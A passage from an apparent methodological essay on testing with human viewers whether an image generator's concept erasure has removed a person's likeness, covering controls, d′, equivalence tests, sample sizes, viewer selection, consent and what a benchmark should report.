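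The match isn't perfect, because fakes often circulate with a caption that names the target, and people who expect to see someone may accept a weaker likeness. Testers could allow for this by asking a second question after each naming attempt, such as "Could this be Barack Obama?" The naming attempt has to come first because the question gives away the answer. Wei and colleagues ordered the tasks in their study of de-identified photographs for a similar reason. Raters judged single faces before they saw any pairs, so that an original photograph couldn't influence how realistic an altered one looked.

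A line-up can detect a likeness that is too weak to bring a name to mind, but the result depends on the other faces in it. If the target is the only bald man, viewers can pick him out without recognising him. All the wrong options should fit the same description as the target, and some line-ups should leave the target out to measure how often viewers pick someone anyway. The results should also be compared with guessing. In the line-ups that Nguyen and colleagues used to test SUGAR, 80–100% of participants failed to match each erased face, but someone choosing at random among five pictures and "none of the above" would fail 83% of the time.

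Same-or-different judgements suit targets whom the viewers don't know. The Glasgow Face Matching Test, which psychologists use to measure how well people match unfamiliar faces, has 20 matching and 20 non-matching pairs of photographs, all taken on one day. The Kent Face Matching Test uses photographs taken several months apart. An erasure test should follow the Kent test and pair each generated picture with a photograph from a different occasion, because a fake has to resemble the person rather than one snapshot.

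Similarity ratings capture degrees of resemblance. Alper and colleagues had online workers compare SDXL's pictures of 100 celebrities with real photographs on a five-point scale, and collected nine ratings for each. It is hard to tell from an average rating how many viewers recognized the person. An average of 2.5 could mean that everyone saw a vague resemblance, or that half the viewers saw the target (a 4) and half saw a stranger (a 1). Ratings are therefore most useful for comparing versions of one method, and free naming should be the main result.

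### Four sources of pictures

Viewers should see pictures from four sources, in random order and without labels:

- **Real photographs of the target** show whether the viewers know the face and are paying attention.
- **Pictures from the unaltered generator** show how good a likeness there was to erase.
- **Pictures from the altered generator** are the ones under test.
- **Pictures from a reference model**, given the same names and descriptions, show how often viewers see the target when the generator knows nothing about that person.

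An experiment that involved no erasure shows why the real photographs matter. In *A Study of the Human Perception of Synthetic Faces*, Shen, RichardWebster and colleagues (2021) tested whether a synthetic face reveals the real people whose photographs were used to make it. Sixty-six online workers saw pairs of faces and answered "same" or "different". When a pair combined a real face with a synthetic one made partly from it, they said "same" about half the time (49.1% for one synthesis method and 50.7% for another). On its own, this could suggest that the synthetic faces had lost much of the original likeness.

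But the workers also said "same" for 50.3% of pairs that showed one real person twice and for 52.2% of pairs that showed two different real people. These results on real photographs show that the workers couldn't do the task, so their answers aren't evidence about the synthetic faces. Shen and colleagues point to the known difficulty of matching unfamiliar faces. Carelessness may also have contributed, since Megreya and Bindemann's students got 75–84% right, although on an easier set of pairs.

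In erasure research, the test that comes closest to using the full set of sources concerns cats. In *What Remains After Concept Erasure?* (2026), three raters judged 20 pictures from each of four conditions, and the majority decided whether a cat was recognisable. They recognised a cat in 18 of the 20 pictures from the original generator and in 1 of the 20 made after UCE had erased the concept. An intervention designed to bring the cat back raised the count to 12, while a matched random control gave 2. The control result makes it unlikely that just any disturbance of the model would have had the same effect.

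If nobody can build a reference model, testers can use pictures of invented people as controls. They could ask the altered generator for "Jolie Fuster", one of Alper and colleagues' invented names, and count how often viewers say "Jodie Foster". They would need to check that the invented name doesn't itself evoke the target, the way both spellings of Thandiwe Newton's name evoke her. A name that did would raise the control rate and make the erasure look better than it was.

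The choice of targets also needs checking. *Z-Erase* (2026), which describes an erasure method for a newer type of generator, reports that the generator could not draw every celebrity faithfully. The researchers chose 50 targets for each group after comparing its pictures with the prompts by eye. A recognition test can screen targets more systematically by leaving out anyone whom viewers rarely name in the unaltered generator's pictures.

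### Which inputs and how much of the picture

An erasure can easily pass a test that prompts only with the target's name, so the test should also cover alternative spellings, descriptions of the person's appearance, photographs if the generator accepts them, starting noises found by inversion, and images generated after a little further training. For example, inversion recovered Taylor Swift's likeness after an erasure that had withstood every prompt-based attack. The reference model must undergo the same tests, and inversion also needs the comparison with strangers' photographs.

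People who want a likeness generate many pictures and keep the best, so a test on randomly chosen pictures understates what a determined user could achieve. The test could also include a set of selected pictures, which seems to have no precedent in erasure studies. Someone who knows the target, but not which model made which picture, would choose the best five of every hundred pictures from the altered generator and do the same for the reference model, so that any skill in choosing helps both equally.

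Viewers should normally see the whole picture, because people looking at a fake photograph see the hair, clothes and setting, and these can be enough to suggest a person, as with the altered picture of Al Gore. Face researchers often remove everything around the face, which made sense for their questions. Davies-Thompson and colleagues covered the hair, chin and ears, and Huang and colleagues, who built the AlignFace measure, masked the background so that it wouldn't distract their raters. A second group could see the same pictures cropped to the face. If the first group names a politician in 30% of pictures and the second in 5%, most of the remaining likeness comes from outside the face, and changing the face further won't remove it.

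Each viewer should also see each target only once, because someone who has just looked at a clear photograph of Taylor Swift will more easily see her in a vague likeness. With 40 targets and four sources, testers can divide the viewers into four groups and rotate the sources so that each viewer sees every target once, ten from each source. Testers should mix in pictures of other people to keep viewers from working out who the targets are.

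The test needs to assign sets of faces to raters in strict rotation. Wei and colleagues prepared balanced sets of de-identified faces but didn't assign them in strict order, so 78 of their 312 combinations of face and method received only one rating, and one set had no rater.

### Separating recognition from guessing

Some viewers name a celebrity whenever a picture looks vaguely familiar, while others speak up only when they are sure. Signal detection theory separates this habit from the ability to tell the pictures apart. It assumes that every picture gives the viewer some feeling of familiarity, which varies along a bell curve, and that the viewer names the target whenever the feeling passes a personal threshold. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the curve for the pictures under test and the curve for the control pictures:

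$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

$H$ is the share of test pictures in which viewers name the target, and $F$ is the share of control pictures in which they do. The function $z$ converts a share into a number of standard deviations from the middle of the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 16% becomes about −1.

Suppose viewers name the target in 90% of pictures generated before the erasure, 12% of those generated after it, and 9% of those from the reference model.

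| Source | Target named | z | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered generator | 90% | 1.28 | 1.28 + 1.34 = 2.62 |
| Altered generator | 12% | −1.17 | −1.17 + 1.34 = 0.17 |
| Reference model | 9% | −1.34 | |

Sensitivity falls from about 2.6 to about 0.17. Viewers would have named the target in 9% of pictures anyway, perhaps because the prompt asked for a man in a dark suit at a podium, so the 12% does not mean that the erasure fails in one picture out of eight.

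Viewers who guess more freely might name the target in 31% of the altered generator's pictures and 25% of the reference model's. Their d′ is 0.18, almost the same as before, although their raw rate is more than twice as high. Very cautious viewers might name the target in only 3% of the altered generator's pictures but in 0.3% of the reference model's. The 3% suggests better erasure than the earlier 12%, but d′ is 0.87, so these viewers can tell the two sources apart much more easily.

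The formula doesn't work when a rate is exactly 0% or 100%, because $z$ is then infinite. A common correction is to add half a recognition to the count and one picture to the total, so that 0 out of 50 becomes 0.5 / 51, or about 1%. The theory fits the yes-or-no question ("Could this be Barack Obama?") better than free naming, where a viewer has thousands of possible answers. Testers can still calculate d′ for free naming by treating the target's name as "yes" and everything else as "no", but they should report the raw rates beside it.

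Averages over several targets can hide a failure. If viewers name one target in 93% of pictures and nine others in 3% each, the average is 12%, even though the erasure failed for the first target.

### Showing that a difference is small

Suppose that the 12% and the 9% each come from 100 judgements. An ordinary significance test finds no reliable difference between them (p is about 0.5), but that doesn't show that the altered generator is no better at drawing the target than one that never saw the target. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −5.5 to 11.5 percentage points, so viewers may well recognise the target much more often in the altered generator's pictures than in the control pictures. If a non-significant result counted as success, developers could pass most easily by testing very few pictures.

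An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. The tester decides in advance how large a difference is acceptable, and the erasure passes only if the data rule out anything larger. The full version checks both directions. For a target, the upper limit matters most, since the reference standard is one-sided. If $p_A$ and $p_R$ are the naming rates for the altered generator and the reference model, $n_A$ and $n_R$ the numbers of judgements, and $\delta$ the margin, the erasure passes when

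$$(p_A - p_R) + 1.645\sqrt{\frac{p_A(1-p_A)}{n_A} + \frac{p_R(1-p_R)}{n_R}} < \delta$$

The left side is the largest difference compatible with the data at 95% confidence. The table applies the formula to the same rates, 12% and 9%, with a five-point margin.

| Judgements per source | Ordinary test finds a difference? | Largest compatible difference | Passes the equivalence test? |
|---|---|---|---|
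| 100 | No | 10.1 points | No |
| 1,000 | Yes | 5.3 points | No |
| 1,500 | Yes | 4.8 points | Yes |

With 100 judgements, a developer who relies on the ordinary test claims success with almost no evidence. With 1,500 judgements, the target is measurably easier to recognise than in the control pictures, but the developer can show that the excess is below the margin.

The margin should depend on how much exposure the target could tolerate, not on how many viewers the developer can afford. A margin of five points is generous. If one picture in twenty shows the target when it otherwise wouldn't, someone who generates 20 pictures has a 64% chance of getting at least one. Narrower margins require many more judgements. If the true rate is 9% for both models, an 80% chance of passing requires about 400 judgements per source for a margin of five points, 2,500 for two points and 10,000 for one point.

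In an equivalence test, careless viewers make everything look equivalent. Shen and colleagues' workers, for example, would have appeared to show that synthetic faces are equivalent to strangers' faces. A pass should therefore count only if the same viewers name the target in a high share of real photographs, with the required share fixed in advance.

The same method can measure damage to adjacent identities by comparing the altered generator with the unaltered one. If viewers name the target's sister in 85% of pictures from the unaltered generator, the altered generator passes if that rate has dropped by no more than, say, five points, judged by the lower confidence limit of the difference.

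### What no recognitions can prove

Many erasure papers use about 50 pictures per person, and a result of 0 out of 50 looks conclusive. If the true recognition rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no recognitions in 50 independent pictures is $(1-p)^{50}$. Setting this to 5% gives

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/50} \approx 0.058$$

So the true recognition rate could still be nearly 6%. A tester needs 299 pictures with no recognitions to show that the rate is below 1%, and about 3,000 to show that it is below 0.1%.

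Smaller samples provide even weaker evidence. After erasure with UCE, raters recognised a cat in one of 20 pictures, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 22%. The line-ups for SUGAR collected 579 answers across 40 faces and two methods, or about seven per combination. If all seven viewers fail to find an erased person, as many as 35% of similar viewers might still succeed.

These calculations optimistically assume that judgements are independent. One viewer's answers tend to be correlated, because a viewer with a poor memory for faces will miss the target in most pictures. A standard correction divides the number of judgements by $1 + (m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of judgements per viewer and $\rho$ is the correlation between them. With 20 judgements per viewer and a modest correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 2.9, so 1,500 judgements give about as much information as 520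 independent ones. Judgements of pictures of the same target are also correlated.

Wei and colleagues dealt with the first problem by resampling their raters 10,000 times and recalculating the results each time, which shows how much the results depend on who took part. An erasure test could also resample the targets, so that its conclusions don't depend on a few faces that happened to be easy to erase.

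### Choosing the viewers

Free naming makes sense only with viewers who know the target. In the Famous Face Test, participants who can't identify a face hear the person's name and say whether they have come across that person before. If not, the face doesn't count towards their score. An erasure test can use the same rule, asking about the names at the end so that the questions don't reveal the targets. But people often know a name without knowing the face, so a stricter test would ask viewers to identify several other real photographs of each target and count only the viewers who recognise most of them.

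Participants' age matters too. Davies-Thompson and colleagues used separate sets of celebrities for participants aged 18–34 and those aged 35 or over. A test that recruited only students would probably make it look easy to erase an actor who was famous in the 1980s.

Testers also need viewers and targets from several ethnic groups, since Huang and colleagues' raters weighed facial features differently for faces from their own group. Software can't make up for a narrow choice of viewers, because its agreement with people varies by the target's ethnicity and gender. In Alper and colleagues' study, people's ratings correlated with ArcFace-based similarity at 0.74 for white celebrities, 0.72 for Hispanic or Latino ones, 0.44 for Black ones and 0.36 for Asian ones. The correlation was also lower for women (0.47) than for men (0.65). The study included only 100 celebrities, so the figures for each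 group are rough, but they suggest that human viewers are most necessary when the target is Black, Asian or a woman.

Super-recognisers should be tested as a separate group, because they still recognise partly altered faces that most people miss. Combining their results with those of other viewers would raise the average recognition rate slightly and hide that a few people can easily recognise the target. Psychologists select super-recognisers mostly with tests on unfamiliar faces, so an erasure test would still need the familiarity check.

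Attention checks are useful, but attentive raters can fail them. Huang and colleagues put one easy question into each session and discarded all 30 answers from any session in which a rater got it wrong. Wei and colleagues chose three checks before collecting data and excluded raters who failed two. One check required raters to give unaltered photographs an average naturalness score of at least 3 out of 5. Ten of the 24 raters failed it, apparently because software had already sharpened those photographs and they didn't look quite real. A small pilot would probably have exposed the problem.

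### What existing studies asked

Several papers on erasure and identity protection include human judgements, but their questions differ from the one that matters to a target.

Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *No Way To Steal My Face*, add nearly invisible noise to photographs so that generators can't copy the face in them. They had people from their own institution rate how closely the resulting pictures resembled the originals. The table compares this study with five others.

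| Study | Subject | Viewers | What they judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and colleagues | 20 erased and 20 other faces | 60 | Which picture in a line-up shows the same person |
| Thakral and colleagues | Dogs, flowers and birds | 40 | Whether the target is gone and its neighbours remain |
| *Z-Erase* | Erasure in a newer generator | 30 | Picture quality, match to the prompt, variety |
| *What Remains After Concept Erasure?* | Cats | 3 | Whether the cat and the rest of the scene are there |
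| Wei and colleagues | De-identified photographs | 22 | Whether two pictures show the same person |
| Xiong and colleagues | Photographs protected with noise | Not reported | How similar the faces look |

None of these studies seems to have recruited viewers for their familiarity with the targets. Thakral and colleagues did show participants real examples of each breed and flower first, which is a simple way to give them some familiarity. A few examples may be enough for a flower, but people need to see a face in many conditions before they know it well.

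Most of the studies also lack a baseline for false recognitions. Wei and colleagues showed raters each original photograph beside its altered version and told them that one of the two had been altered. The only other pairs were checks with two identical pictures. Raters called 11% of the pairs from CIAGAN, which replaces the face, "the same person". That might reflect a remaining likeness, or raters might say the same about two strangers just as often. Including a few pairs of different people would have helped distinguish these explanations.

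Preferences between methods also don't show whether the person is still recognisable. In Xiong and colleagues' study, 92% of human responses favoured their method over its rivals. This is good evidence that it hid the faces better than the others did, but viewers could have preferred it and still recognised the person every time.

*Z-Erase* rightly criticises earlier work for relying only on automatic detectors, but its three general measures (quality, match to the prompt and variety) don't test whether people recognise the target. After erasure, a generator could still score well on all three by drawing excellent, varied pictures of that person.

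### Private individuals

Celebrity classifiers cannot identify a private person, and only friends, relatives and colleagues know that person's face well. Ren and colleagues showed that testing with such people is practical.

For a private target, the test has to begin with photographs, descriptions or further training, because the generator probably never learned the person's name. The control pictures can come from strangers who are certainly absent from the training data. A dozen acquaintances could each look at 25 of the altered generator's pictures, mixed in with many pictures of other people. That gives 300 judgements but only 12 independent viewers, so even if none of them recognises the target, as many as 22% of similar acquaintances could still do so. A very close friend may be unusually good at spotting the target, so the most accurate viewer's results are worth reporting separately.

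Testing on acquaintances raises a problem of consent. To check that the generator can't produce the target's likeness, testers have to try to produce it and then show the results to people whose opinion the target cares about. The target should therefore approve the prompts, the viewers and the number of pictures, and be able to stop the test at any time. Neutral scenes are enough, since people can recognise a face without seeing it in a degrading picture. The acquaintances also have to agree, because they learn from the invitation that the target has asked for an erasure.

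Wei and colleagues' procedure is a reasonable start. Their raters knew that the faces belonged to real people, promised not to save the images, and could leave by closing the page. The website recorded no names or addresses. That promise is not enough when viewers know the person, so it would be safer to show the pictures on the tester's own computer and delete them afterwards.

If the target doesn't want acquaintances involved, strangers could be trained as observers by studying many varied photographs and videos of the target over several days. They would qualify by picking out new photographs of the target from among those of lookalikes, for instance with 90% accuracy. This proposal rests on the finding that varied encounters build familiarity. It is unknown whether a few days' training can approach years of friendship, so a test with trained observers provides weaker evidence than one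 with acquaintances. Forensic specialists could also compare generated pictures with photographs and might notice an accurately reproduced ear that everyone else overlooked, but their results are weak evidence of whether casual viewers would recognize the target.

### What a tester can certify

A recognition test can support a claim about particular viewers, inputs and settings. A certificate might state that, for five listed kinds of input, 200 people who know the target named the target in this version's pictures at most two percentage points more often than in the reference model's. That would be evidence that this version meets the name standard or the reference standard, depending on the inputs.

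No finite test can show that a generator meets the any-input standard, because someone may later find an untested input that produces the target. Viewers also cannot tell whether a generator meets the retraining standard, because a model may draw the target badly and still be influenced by the target's photographs.

A certificate also applies only to the version the testers examined. If the developer updates the model, or researchers publish a stronger attack, the test needs repeating. If people can download the model, the certificate should cover further training, since users can do that themselves. The developer shouldn't choose the pictures or the margin. The tester should publish both, along with the rules for excluding viewers, before anyone sees a result.

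### What a benchmark should report

1. The standard of erasure under test, and the margin chosen in advance.
2. The targets, how the testers chose them, and how often viewers recognise them in the unaltered generator's pictures.
3. The generator's version, its guidance strength and number of denoising steps, and every prompt or other input.
4. The number of pictures generated for each picture shown, and who made the selection.
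5. The reference model, or the strangers or invented people who replaced it.
6. Naming rates for all four sources, with confidence intervals and d′, for each target as well as on average.
7. The result of the equivalence test, with the numbers of viewers, pictures and judgements.
8. How the viewers know the target, their ages and ethnic groups, the number excluded and why, and separate results for super-recognisers.
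9. Results for whole pictures and for faces alone.
10. The same figures for adjacent identities, including the person most affected.
11. ArcFace similarity and classifier results for the same pictures, including the cases in which they disagree with the viewers.
12. The consent that the testers obtained from targets and viewers, and what happened to the pictures afterwards.
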